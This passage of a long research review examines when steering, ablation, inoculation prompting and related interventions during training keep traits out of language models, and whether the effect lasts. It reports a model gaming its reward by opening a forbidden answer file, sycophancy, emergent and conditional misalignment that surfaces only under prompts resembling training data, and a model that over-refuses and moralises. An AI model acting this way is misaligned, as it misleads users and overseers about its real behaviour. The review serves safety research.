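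A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why. Suppose that three numbers a, b and c stand for the strengths of the three parts, and the network needs their product to equal 1. With the loss ½(1 − abc)², gradient descent changes a at the rate

da/dt = bc(1 − abc)

If all three start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01. If b and c are already 1, the rate is 0.9, which is about 90 times faster. Each part learns slowly while the others are weak, so the circuit stays on a plateau and then forms quickly.

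This might explain why BERT recovered so differently from Fel and colleagues' linear network, which already had a working readout and so had no plateau to cross. Suppressing a feature early could also keep its supporting parts from developing, leaving a plateau when the suppression ends. By then, the model may have learned another strategy that removes much of the pressure to cross it. If so, the effects of an early intervention could last longer than those of a late one, but only for features that need several parts to develop together. Singh and colleagues did not test this, because they applied their clamps from the start of training and did not vary when the clamps ended.

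Singh and colleagues' network also had spare capacity, which makes lasting removal harder. After training, the strongest induction head could solve 98% of the examples on its own, but ablating it reduced accuracy by only about one percentage point because weaker heads compensated. When they disabled all but one of the second-layer heads throughout training, the network still learned the task, though more slowly, no matter which head they kept. Intervening on a single head, early or late in training, would therefore probably fail to remove the ability.

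A structure that forms first does not necessarily last. The ability to learn from examples in the prompt, which induction heads support, can fade as a strategy that is slower to develop replaces it. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) found that this ability persisted if the query image exactly matched one of the examples in the prompt, a change to the data that removed the slower strategy's long-run advantage. In this case, persistence depended on which strategy the data favoured in the long run, as in the linear theory. The BERT result, by contrast, suggests that a model can remain stuck with a worse strategy for a long time.

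### Choosing in advance where a concept will form

Instead of suppressing a concept, developers could decide at the start of training where the model will represent it, so that they can remove it cleanly later. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, tested this on small networks that compress a colour into four or five numbers and then reconstruct it. They scaled each compressed vector ẑ to length 1 and added a penalty for examples labelled "red":

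1 − ⟨ẑ, v⟩

where v is a direction chosen beforehand. The penalty is zero when a red example points exactly along v. Only about 83 of the 96,064 training examples carried the label. A related method, gradient routing, instead controls which weights each example can change.

Attraction alone was enough to remove red temporarily. Projecting out v raised the reconstruction error for red from 0 to 0.28 and left unrelated colours such as lime and purple unchanged. Permanent removal, in which Fraser and Wielopolski set the weights for that dimension to zero, was less precise. It raised the error by 0.33 for red and 0.34 for cyan, because the network had used the same dimension for both.

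They solved this by first pushing all colours away from the chosen dimension and then drawing red into it. In a run of 1,500 steps, the repulsion was strongest at the start, the attraction to red dominated from around step 200, and the main repulsion term had nearly vanished by step 750. Zeroing the weights then raised the error for red by 0.34 and had no measurable effect on cyan. These figures come from the most selective of the best-performing models among 60 runs, and precision varied considerably across the runs.

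The order of the two forces seems to matter, since Fraser and Wielopolski could not find constant strengths that worked well. In *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a summary of the work, they write that they apply the repulsion early "while the space is still malleable". They also cite Achille and colleagues' research on critical periods in neural networks as a reason for acting early. But they tuned the schedule by hand, watching how the representations developed, and did not compare it with the same schedule started later. The failure of constant strengths shows that changing the balance between the forces helped, but leaves open whether the changes had to come early in training.

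An earlier version of the method started the anchoring late. According to the project write-up *side quests in curriculum learning and regularization*, the network first trained on only six colours, and the anchor took effect once their positions had stabilised. In about a quarter of runs, the colours ended up in a crumpled arrangement. Training on all colours from the start avoided the problem. However, the crumpling began during the six-colour phase, before the anchor was active, so the narrow early data probably caused it rather than the late anchoring.

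None of these experiments continued training after deleting red. Since reconstructing red still lowers the loss, Fel and colleagues' theory would predict that further training on the same colours would bring it back, however cleanly it was deleted. Fraser and Wielopolski also warn that the deletion may leave traces that help someone recover the concept. In a follow-on project, *SCA2*, z0u plans to test anchoring in small transformers and later in language models, with sycophancy as the leading candidate for a safety target. The published milestones don't include comparing start times or testing further training after removal.

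### From grammar and colours to safety traits

In these experiments, researchers decide when a structure can form, so they can test causes that observation would miss. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the attachment score and grammatical ability across 25 BERT models that differed only in random seed, yet using a penalty to suppress the attention pattern during training clearly damaged grammar. They acknowledge that the penalty might also have affected something closely tied to the pattern, so the cause could be a related structure rather than the one they measured.

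Applying the same approach to a trait like sycophancy would be harder. A parser can label grammatical relations in millions of sentences, and a formula can identify red, but whether an answer flatters the user often depends on what is true and what the user believes. Many heads and layers may also contribute to the trait, with no single attention pattern to penalise. Even if early suppression worked, post-training can reintroduce sycophancy if human raters prefer agreeable answers. Chen and colleagues' BERT models underwent no comparable change in training, because they continued pretraining on the same books and encyclopedia articles after the suppression ended.

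## Steering and penalising features during fine-tuning

Steering or penalising a feature during fine-tuning can keep an unwanted trait out of a language model. It is much less clear whether the protection lasts, because most trials keep the intervention on for the whole run and then use the weakest of the four tests, which checks the model as soon as training ends. The trials offer some evidence on when to start. Preventative steering can reduce a trait the model already has, but some other methods may work only if they start before the trait forms.

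### Adding a trait to keep it out of the weights

*Persona vectors* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced preventative steering and tested it on two open models, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion. Given only a short description of a trait, the researchers' program writes the contrasting prompts used to find the persona vector. They focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts).

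To test whether they could prevent these traits, the researchers built fine-tuning datasets that cause them. One consisted of wrong answers to mathematics problems, and a model trained on it became more evil, more sycophantic and more likely to make things up. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations.

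The researchers first trained on such data as usual and then steered the finished model away from the trait. This reversed the change in personality but lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They then steered towards the trait during training and switched the steering off afterwards. The models largely kept their good behaviour, with little or no loss on MMLU. Anthropic compares the method to a vaccine, because the steering already supplies the change in personality that the data would otherwise train into the model.

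A toy model makes this explanation more precise and gives a prediction about timing. Let h be the model's own activation along the trait direction, a the activation that would best fit the training data, and s the amount that steering adds. With the loss ½(h + s − a)², gradient descent changes h at the rate

dh/dt = a − s − h

A model without the trait starts at h = 0. Without steering, h rises to a and the model acquires the trait. If s = a, the steering supplies all of the trait needed to fit the data, so h stays at zero. If s is larger than a, h falls to a − s, so the model ends up with less of the trait than it had at the start.

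In this toy model, it matters when the steering ends but not when it starts. If the steering continues for long enough, h settles at a − s, however late the steering began. If the steering stops and training continues on the same data, h climbs back towards a. With a = 1 and s = 1.5, h is at −0.5 when the steering stops and takes 2.71 units of time to reach 0.9, compared with 2.30 for a model that starts from zero and is never steered. Steering only early in fine-tuning would therefore delay the trait slightly, while steering only late could remove it.

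A real network might learn a narrow way of fitting the data while the steering is on, which would leave less pressure to learn the trait later. To check this directly, researchers could steer one model during the first half of fine-tuning and another during the second half, then train both for the same number of further steps without steering.

### Learning new facts, and steering on harmless data

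Preventative steering is meant to keep traits out of the weights, but it might keep out useful knowledge too. Its developers tested this by teaching Qwen 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended. Such training can encourage hallucination, because new facts and invented ones are both things the model would not previously have said.

Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%, but also made the model hallucinate more. Steering the finished model strongly enough to return hallucination to its original level cut accuracy on the new facts to 37%. With preventative steering, accuracy was 79% at the same level of hallucination, and the MMLU score did not fall. The model can therefore learn most of the new facts without hallucinating more, though it learns fewer than with ordinary fine-tuning.

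The researchers also steered the model while training it on correct medical advice, which does not cause any of the three traits. Sycophancy and hallucination fell from their ordinary levels to about zero, and the MMLU score hardly changed. The toy model gives the same result because any steering pushes h below zero when a = 0. The steering stayed on throughout this training, so the experiment did not test whether the protection survives benign fine-tuning. In both follow-up experiments, as in the original one, the researchers tested the models straight after the run.

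### Ablating the concept instead

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, projects a concept's directions out of the activations during fine-tuning and restores them afterwards. This also removes the gradient's components along those directions. Steering changes the gradient's value, because the later layers receive a different input, but the whole gradient still reaches the activation.

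In Fel and colleagues' linear network, ablation preserved the unwanted encoding that the network had already learned. If a model has not yet learned the trait, ablation instead keeps it from forming along the ablated direction. This would favour ablating before the trait appears, although the trait can still form along other directions, just as an ablated feature can regrow elsewhere.

Ablation also shifts the activations, which complicates the comparison. If a model's activation along v is normally −2, setting it to zero has the same immediate effect as adding 2v. *Persona Vectors* suggests that ablation worked for evil and sycophancy because it accidentally steered towards the trait.

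Casademunt's team later tested the two effects separately in a Qwen model and a Mistral model, using data that cause emergent misalignment. In one model, shifting the activations without blocking the gradient worked almost as well as the full method. In the other, the shift alone did nothing, but blocking the gradient alone gave most of the benefit. Nobody has explained the difference. The toy model describes only the shift, so a developer would need to know which effect is at work to predict how long the protection will last. These results, too, come from models tested at the end of fine-tuning.

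The two methods also differ in what developers need to start. Casademunt and colleagues find some of their directions by comparing a model's activations before and after ordinary fine-tuning, so developers must first train a model that learns the unwanted behaviour. Developers can compute a persona vector from only the original model and a description of the trait, but they must know which trait to expect.

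### Do steering and prompting both explain the trait away?

Inoculation prompting applies the idea behind preventative steering to text. Developers add an instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then leave it out when people use the model. The usual explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the behaviour. If a prompt asks for malice, for example, the model can learn to give a malicious answer by following the instruction, without becoming malicious in general.

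In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tested whether this explanation also covers preventative steering. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on evil answers with either a steering vector or a prompt, then removed the vector or prompt and had another model score its replies to 20 open-ended questions from 0 to 100 for evilness. Both methods reduced how much of the trait the model acquired.

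If a prompt or steering vector explains the trait away, adding it should make the training data easier to predict. Evil prompts and weak steering did lower the loss on evil answers, but steering strong enough to protect the model well raised it. Similarly, the toy model's loss is lowest at s = a, where the gradient along the trait direction is zero, and stronger steering raises the loss and reverses the gradient. Grant and colleagues found this reversal in the real model, whereas prompts only moved the gradient closer to zero. Explaining away therefore describes weak steering reasonably well, but strong steering makes training reduce the trait.

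They also changed the gradient directly during one pass through the training data. The table gives the evilness score when they left the gradient alone, removed its component along a chosen direction, or forced that component to push the activation down or up.

| Training data and direction | Gradient unchanged | Component removed | Pushed down | Pushed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil data, evil vector | 76 | 78 | 9 | 94 |
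| Evil data, random vector | 76 | 75 | 80 | 71 |
| Ordinary data, evil vector | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

Forcing down the gradient's component along the evil vector nearly prevented the trait, but removing that component gave no protection. The model must have been able to learn evilness along other directions, which the toy model leaves out. The result also means that a weaker gradient along the evil vector cannot fully explain why inoculation prompts work. Forcing the component up or down eventually made the models incoherent, so this is evidence about causes rather than a usable method. Casademunt's team had more success blocking gradients in one of their models, perhaps because they chose directions that fine-tuning was known to change.

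The protection probably doesn't come entirely from the model learning to be evil only when the vector or prompt is present. If it did, any distinctive vector or prompt should work as a cue, but random vectors and unrelated prompts protected the model poorly. This learned association may still play some part, because changing the model's standing instructions between training and testing lowered the evilness score further.

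The most useful experiment on timing used models that already had the trait. Grant and colleagues first fine-tuned some copies on moderately or intensely evil answers, then fine-tuned them on evil data again with either preventative steering or inoculation prompting. Steering reduced the existing trait, as the toy model predicts for a late start. Prompting was ineffective in these models, although other researchers have used it to reduce existing traits in different settings. A developer who discovers the trait late may therefore still be able to use steering, while prompting is a safer choice before the trait appears. The experiment is evidence about when to start a defence, but not about how long its effect lasts, because the models had no further training after the defence ended.

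### Four ways to change what preference data teach

The experiments so far used data designed to cause a particular trait. *Anatomy of Post-Training* extends the idea to preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better-labelled of two answers to the same prompt. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

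The argument starts from a standard result. If training maximises a reward r while penalising the model for moving away from its starting point, the best final model is

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Here π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose part of the reward comes from an unwanted concept, such as flattery. Developers can make flattery more likely in advance, with steering or an inoculation prompt, so that the weights have less to learn. They can also subtract a flattery score from the reward (reward shaping) or filter out the examples that teach flattery.

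The researchers first tested all four methods on traits they had planted. To teach a Llama model with 8 billion weights a trait, they rewrote the answers to 5% of the prompts in an instruction dataset and created new pairs for 5% of the prompts in a preference dataset. The traits included overconfidence, formality and a habit of mentioning goblins, which appeared in half of the answers on one set of tasks. The methods substantially reduced these traits, although filtering individual tokens was less reliable for traits spread across a whole answer.

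Unplanned side effects were harder to prevent. Ordinary preference training on Olmo 3's dataset made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion weights, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. The models had learned to work around steering towards refusal. It worked better when the researchers applied it to the rejected answers instead of the preferred ones, because some rejected answers were refusals, and training on them was teaching the models not to refuse.

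The methods had little effect on sycophancy. The starting model was already sycophantic, preference training changed this only slightly, and reward shaping brought it back to roughly the starting level at best. A separate attempt to reduce flattery in answers about physics had no statistically significant effect. *Anatomy of Post-Training* attributes this to too few examples carrying a clear signal for the methods to remove. All of these measurements were taken after preference training, and no later stage tested whether the successful changes lasted.

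### Sycophancy in models with up to 32 billion weights

Fel and colleagues had more success in a setting where preference training strongly increased sycophancy. They measured sycophancy by asking a model a factual multiple-choice question, telling it its answer was wrong, and counting how often it changed its answer. In most of the training pairs, a large Qwen model wrote the preferred answer and a small one wrote the rejected answer. The large model is more than ten times as sycophantic as the small one, so the trained model seems to pick up the trait from general differences between the two models' answers.

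Few individual pairs looked sycophantic. A language model flagged fewer than 1% of them, and removing 30,000 pairs with a probe reduced the trait only slightly. Fel and colleagues therefore penalised the model's reliance on the sycophancy direction when it compared the two answers. Their most successful penalty multiplies the slope of the preference along v by the activation along v:

ν = ⟨∇s(z), v⟩ ⟨z, v⟩

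where s(z) is how strongly the model prefers one answer to the other. Training then penalises the average of ν², as described earlier.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, this kept sycophancy near its level before preference training and preserved almost all the gains on other tasks. It also worked in models with 13 and 32 billion parameters, though the estimates were least certain for the largest. Preventative steering worked moderately well. Filtering, reward shaping and inoculation prompting reduced sycophancy only about as much as a lower learning rate would have for the same loss of learning.

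The learning-rate comparison matters because a method that merely slows training can appear to remove a trait, which would return with more training, along with the missing skills. The reliance penalty did better than slower training alone, so it changed what the model learned as well as how much. Fel and colleagues reproduced up to 76% of the reduction in sycophancy by copying five consecutive layers from the penalised model into an ordinary one, so the change was in the weights, mostly in the layers just before the penalty.

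The model still represented sycophancy. A newly fitted probe detected it perfectly throughout training, and the original direction remained fairly accurate. If developers continued preference training on similar data without the penalty, the model could rely on the feature again without relearning it. The penalty stayed on for all 975 steps of the measured run, so the reduction in sycophancy passed only the first test of durability.

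### Reward hacking and the cost of starting late

The number-puzzle experiment gives a clearer reason to intervene early. Fel and colleagues trained a 9-billion-weight Qwen model by reinforcement learning. The model attempted each puzzle 32 times, and training made the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. The model could open the forbidden file or take an honest shortcut, because the answer was always the lowest number in a range given in the prompt.

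In ordinary training, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. With a penalty based on an internal cheating score, the model stopped opening the file within about ten updates, and by the end of the 150 updates it solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly. Discarding the attempts that opened the file worked in only one of three runs.

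These results come from penalties applied from the start, while most attempts were still honest. The same penalty would probably fail if it began after cheating had taken over. Its strength for each group of attempts was

λ_g = 0.4 × min(1, σ_g/σ_ref)

where σ_g is how much the rewards vary within the group and σ_ref is how much they varied at the beginning. If all 32 attempts open the file and solve the puzzle first time, they earn equal rewards. Then σ_g is zero, and so is the penalty. A different formula could keep the penalty on, but reinforcement learning would still need some honest attempts to reward. The window for an easy correction may therefore close within ten updates, simply because the model no longer tries the alternative.

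The good behaviour carried over to chess puzzles that also came with a forbidden answer file. The original model opened the file in 30% of attempts, the ordinarily trained model in 99%, and the penalised models in at most 0.4%. The change therefore generalises to another task, but the models had no training on chess, so this result doesn't test whether the change survives further training.

Extending an intervention in the hope of making its effect last can also damage the model. In a separate experiment, Fel and colleagues rewarded a Mistral model with 7 billion weights for answers that a frozen copy of the original model represented as less harmful. At the best checkpoint within 50 updates, a standard harmfulness score had fallen from 0.70 to 0.01, and the model still answered 80% of safe requests that sounded dangerous. After 400 updates, the score was still 0.01, but the model answered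 only 40% of those requests and often moralised at length.

### Misalignment that standard tests miss

Even the first test of durability can give a false pass. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models that looked well behaved on the usual questions but misbehaved when a prompt resembled their training data. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on data that cause emergent misalignment and applied three remedies: mixing in harmless data, training on harmless data afterwards, and inoculation prompting.

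In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. The rate rose to 25% when the researchers asked for answers in a format that resembled code, so developers who used only the standard questions would have missed most of the problem.

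Training on harmless data afterwards worked better. After 10,000 examples, the rate of bad behaviour with the code-like format was only 0.41%, though still about ten times the rate without it. This remedy acts on the data rather than on features, but it shows that benign fine-tuning can remove most of a bad behaviour while leaving traces that only certain prompts reveal. The same could happen to good behaviour trained into a model, so durability tests need to include prompts that resemble the original training as well as general ones.

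Inoculation prompts became triggers themselves, as misalignment returned under instructions with similar wording, sometimes even when those instructions meant the opposite. Training the model on answers it had written itself reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. With the exact inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 12% of the time after training on its own answers and 22% after training on another model's.

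Dubiński and colleagues did not test preventative steering. Steering adds no text during training that a later prompt could resemble, which may make accidental triggers less likely. But Anthropic found that instructions encouraging a trait activate its persona vector, so a prompt could reproduce some of the internal change that steering caused during training. A steered model that scores well on neutral questions could still have learned to show the trait when given such a prompt.

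### Moving the inoculation to midtraining

Developers might avoid accidental triggers by inoculating with a word that has no ordinary meaning. The model would have to learn the word first, so developers would need to introduce it before post-training. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried this on a 120-billion-parameter model in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. During midtraining, they added 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that behave unsafely in a quarantine mode, marked by an invented token, and normally everywhere else. They later trained the model to give dangerous advice, with instructions saying that it was in this mode.

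Without the token, the model gave risky advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model not trained on the documents. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. A model that received the same instructions without midtraining on the documents showed no such benefit, so the documents were responsible.

Unlike the feature-level trials, this experiment included ordinary training between the early intervention and the final test. After midtraining, the model was trained on 200,000 conversations (about 258 million tokens) that never mentioned quarantine mode. What it had learned about the token still affected the next stage after this benign fine-tuning. An intervention in midtraining can therefore last into post-training, at least when it changes the data.

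But starting earlier did not give better protection. Ordinary inoculation prompting, applied only while the model learned the dangerous advice, reduced the risky advice more than the midtraining method did and performed about as well on the broader tests. The midtraining method also did not work reliably in models with 30 and 550 billion weights. The invented token did not solve the problem of triggers either, because prompts similar to those used in the dangerous training could bring back the misbehaviour without the token.

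## Observing checkpoints: when features form and when they settle

Checkpoints from ordinary training runs show when a model first represents a feature and when that representation stops changing. Developers can't target a feature before it forms, and if its representation is still changing, an edit may soon no longer match it. But checkpoint studies only observe training, so they can suggest when an intervention might last but can't show that it does.

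### Character traits in the first 0.22% of pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for persona vectors for four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour) in 17 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens into training. A model fresh from pretraining does not reliably follow instructions, so they had it continue a story about a character named Alex, who was described as having either the trait or its opposite. They extracted a vector at each checkpoint and added it to the activations while the model continued neutral prompts. Another language model then scored how strongly the trait came through.

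The first usable vectors appeared at 13 billion tokens, or 0.22% of the run. Before that, the model's text was too incoherent to use or did not express the traits, so the features may have formed earlier than this method can detect. The traits developed at different rates. Steering towards evil reached its full effect almost at once, while steering towards humour barely worked even at the end of pretraining. Random vectors of the same size did almost nothing.

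Vectors from these early checkpoints still steered the finished assistant, though later ones generally worked better. The results were similar in Apertus, a model with 8 billion weights, whose earliest public checkpoint comes 1.4% of the way through pretraining. But Apertus's vectors for evil had almost no effect on the post-trained model when they came from checkpoints in the first 13 trillion of its 15 trillion pretraining tokens.

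Olmo 3's post-training has three steps: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, DPO, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Supervised fine-tuning weakened the effect of only the impoliteness vector. The effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors fell during DPO, and reinforcement learning reduced them slightly further. This suppression survived one later stage of training, although that stage probably did little to encourage the traits.

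### Does early formation favour early intervention?

Moskvoretskii and colleagues argue that pretraining, especially its earliest stages, is the natural place to intervene on these traits, because the directions form early and persist. They suggest filtering the data, modifying the gradients or changing the architecture. Such features may well be good targets, but they did not test this by intervening in training, and some of their findings suggest otherwise.

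They suggest that the model forms these directions because they help it predict text. Novels contain villains and flatterers, and a model that can represent such characters predicts their dialogue better. If developers removed the feature at 0.22% of pretraining, the remaining 99.8% of training would reward the model for relearning it. In Fel and colleagues' linear network, that much further training would restore the feature completely. The BERT experiment is more encouraging, since suppressing a structure before it formed could keep it from forming later. But to do the same, developers would have to start before 13 billion tokens, when this method cannot yet produce a vector. They would need another way to identify the trait, just as the BERT experiment used a parser to identify grammar.

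The directions also move. The earliest usable vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their counterparts at the end of pretraining, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. This is still far from chance, because Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, puts the typical value for two unrelated directions in this model at 0.012. But it has very different consequences for steering and ablation. Let e be the early direction and f the final one, both of length 1, with ⟨e, f⟩ = 0.3. Adding e to the activations moves them 0.3 along f, which may be enough to steer the model if the push is strong. Projecting e out of an activation that lies along f gives

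f′ = f − 0.3e

and the part of f′ that lies along f is

⟨f′, f⟩ = 1 − 0.3² = 0.91

An ablation fixed to the early direction would leave 91% of the final feature in place. Early vectors still steer the finished model, but this is weak evidence that early ablation would work.

The cosine may exaggerate how far the trait moves. At a single checkpoint, Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for evil from character descriptions, dialogues and stories. The three vectors had pairwise cosines below 0.5, yet each could steer the model. A trait therefore seems to involve several directions, and each vector captures only some of them. Ablating one vector early in training would still leave the other directions untouched.

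Developers could instead update the direction as training proceeds. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that fine-tuning against a fixed probe failed to change the behaviour, while fine-tuning against continually refitted probes succeeded. However, the penalty itself seems to have driven the activations away from the probe in that study. Developers could also wait until late in pretraining to intervene. The persona vectors changed most in early pretraining and were nearly stable by the end, so a late edit would have a steadier target and less training left to undo it.

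Some of the same researchers have since tested early intervention using training text instead of features. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) found that starting at the first token shaped a model's values better than starting in midtraining, but that midtraining was enough to make the model resist jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass its safety training). The best time to intervene may depend on the behaviour.

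### Representing a trait and acting on it

Other researchers have found much later onsets. She, Li and colleagues (*How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, 2025) tried to steer checkpoints of CrystalCoder towards six emotions. Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through pretraining, although the model could already express anger when prompted to. Sadness, surprise and disgust took longer. However, the researchers briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, extracted their steering vectors differently, and did not scale them to the size of the activations, which varies a lot during pretraining. Some of the difference in onset may therefore come from the method.

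For sycophancy, the disagreement is partly about what to measure. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with misleading cues, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer. They compared activations on questions where the model followed the cue with activations on questions where it did not. In four of five model families, the pretrained model followed the cue less than 4% as often as its post-trained version. The directions found by this comparison had average cosine similarities of only 0.04 to 0.10 before and after post-training, but the pretrained models followed the cues so rarely that the researchers had to use the post-trained models' labels for them.

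These results are compatible with a persona vector forming early in training, because the vector captures the difference between writing a flattering character and writing a blunt one. A model can learn to write a convincing flatterer long before it starts flattering its users.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, traced the behaviour itself across 741 checkpoints from 30 training lineages. They showed each model a short moral story with a verdict already filled in as its own answer, then had the user disagree. At the end of main pretraining, disagreement raised the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model's probability of abandoning the verdict by 24 percentage points more than a neutral remark did. After 2,000 steps of midtraining, which introduced instruction-style data, the difference was 59 points. The sycophancy vector had been usable for nearly 6 trillion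 tokens by then. In Apertus, the main increase came at supervised fine-tuning.

Huang and Cai also found that post-training largely settles which questions a model gives in on most. They tried to predict this pattern in one 8-billion-weight model, Tülu 3, after accounting for how it answered without pressure. Predictions from its own earlier checkpoint, saved after preference training, removed 85% of the remaining error, while predictions from a different assistant built on the same pretrained model removed only 19%. An edit during pretraining might therefore change how sycophantic a model is overall without determining which questions it gives in on.

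Refusal shows a similar gap between what a model represents and what it does. The table compares features for moral content, refusal and evaluation awareness (whether the model represents that it is being tested) in 7-billion-parameter Olmo models. The figures for evaluation awareness come from *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), and the others come from Reblitz-Richardson.

| Feature | Cosine during pretraining | Cosine across post-training |
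|---|---|---|
| Moral content | 0.87 with its final pretrained form at step 1,000, rising to 0.999 | 0.76 with the pretrained form after supervised fine-tuning, then stable |
| Evaluation awareness | No figure | 0.72 with the pretrained form, but at least 0.998 between post-training stages |
| Refusal | 0.93 with its final pretrained form, rising to 1.0 late in pretraining | 0.155 between the pretrained and post-trained forms |

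Moral content forms early, and supervised fine-tuning rotates its directions by about 40 degrees. The refusal direction is mostly new. The pretrained model has only a weak precursor, which does not get closer to the final direction late in pretraining. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing pretrained and post-trained models. The pretrained models already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and post-training strengthens the parts of the network that produce refusals. Developers could therefore intervene on harm recognition during pretraining, but they would have little of the refusal direction to work with until post-training.

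Checkpoint studies can also make early features look more permanent than they are if they omit the earliest checkpoints. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tracked features in the layer that turns activations into predictions. In a model with a billion weights, 24% of the features it identified peaked very early and then faded. When it repeated the analysis without the checkpoints before step 256, that share fell to 0.02%. New features can also appear late. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found them still forming after performance on its grammar task had levelled off.

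### The first steps of fine-tuning

Representations also change most near the start of fine-tuning. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion weights on helpful answers, harmless answers or a mixture of both, for 300 or 400 steps. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

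At each checkpoint, they treated the model's final activation for each prompt as a point in space. Persistent homology describes the shape of such a cloud by joining points that lie within a distance ε of each other and recording which clusters and loops appear and disappear as ε grows. If v_t is the change in the recorded loops between consecutive checkpoints, the share of the total change that happens in the first third of training is

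C = Σ_(t ≤ T/3) v_t / Σ_t v_t

They compared C with its value after shuffling the order of the checkpoints. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and training data, the change was significantly more concentrated in the first third than it was after shuffling. The exception was the one-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on helpful answers. With checkpoints every five steps, the peak came within about the first 20 steps.

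The initial burst may be a general adjustment to conversational data rather than a sign that safety interventions have to happen in the first few steps. During the burst, Malhotra and colleagues could not distinguish models learning to be helpful from models learning to be harmless, and the differences emerged later. In the three models that had only been through pretraining, refusals of harmful prompts stayed at about 2% to 3% throughout, despite the large internal changes. Some rapid movement is expected anyway, because gradients are often largest when the training data first change. The researchers did not intervene during the burst or test whether its effects could be reversed.

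### Steering GPT-2 at nine points

Kannan (2024), in *A Timeline and Analysis for Representation Plasticity in Large Language Models*, did intervene at different times during fine-tuning. The experiment used two small models, GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, which trained on 4,000 trivia questions for 12,000 iterations. Every 1,200 iterations, Kannan extracted an honesty vector x from the model's last layer and immediately used it to change the training loss:

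h′ = h + αx

L = L₀ + α(L₁ − L₀)

Here h is the last layer's activation, L₀ is the ordinary loss, L₁ is the loss calculated from h′, and α sets the strength. Because GPT-2's output layer is linear, adding αx changes each possible next token's score by a fixed amount, regardless of the question. The method therefore provides little evidence about how easily the model's deeper representations can change. It could even backfire, because preventative steering adds a trait in the same way to stop training from building that trait into the weights.

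The outcome was the average score on 100 trivia questions, where answers such as "I don't know" earned a perfect score. GPT-2 Small scored 0.202 without steering and did best with the third and eighth interventions, at 0.466 and 0.579. GPT-2 Medium also did best with those two, but its score rose less, from 0.270 without steering to 0.302 and 0.352. It scored below 0.270 with five of its nine interventions.

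Kannan interprets the two peaks as critical periods. The agreement between the models is interesting, but the statistics are weak. After correction for multiple comparisons, the peaks in GPT-2 Small were significantly better than only the fourth and sixth interventions, and the comparisons for GPT-2 Medium were not corrected. The scoring also can't distinguish greater honesty from declining to answer more often. Kannan also misread a normality test, taking a p-value of 0.40 as evidence that the scores were not normally distributed, though this only led to a more cautious choice of later tests.

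Even a clear peak would not have shown that the change lasts, because Kannan reports no further training without the steering. Suppose an intervention changes a behaviour by g points, and later training erases the change at rate k, leaving ge^(−kt) after time t. Kannan's scores measure g at best. If one checkpoint has g = 10 and k = 1, and another has g = 4 and k = 0.2, the first looks much easier to change, but after two units of further training, 1.4 points remain at the first and 2.7 at the second. Measuring k would have required a fixed period of ordinary fine-tuning after each intervention.

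## Experiments that vary when safety or target data enter training

Several larger experiments include ordinary training after the intervention, but they vary when certain data enter training, not when someone intervenes on a feature. The models have up to 3 billion weights and are pretrained on up to 600 billion tokens, and most of the experiments measure behaviour after at least one later training stage.

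These experiments are indirect evidence about feature-level interventions. When developers add refusals to the pretraining data, they do not control whether the model learns to recognise harm, to refuse, or only to imitate a style. Ablation also removes something that training still rewards, so gradient descent rebuilds it in Fel and colleagues' linear network, whereas new data change what training rewards, at least while they are present. A change made through data could therefore outlast a similar change made by ablation.

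### Safety data from different points in pretraining

In the experiment by Sam and colleagues described earlier, three models were trained only on text rated as safe until safety interventions began, after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. From then on, their data also included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, and dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. In one version of the experiment, a special tag also appeared at random points in harmful text. A fourth model was trained only on safe text throughout, similar to filtering out all hazardous data.

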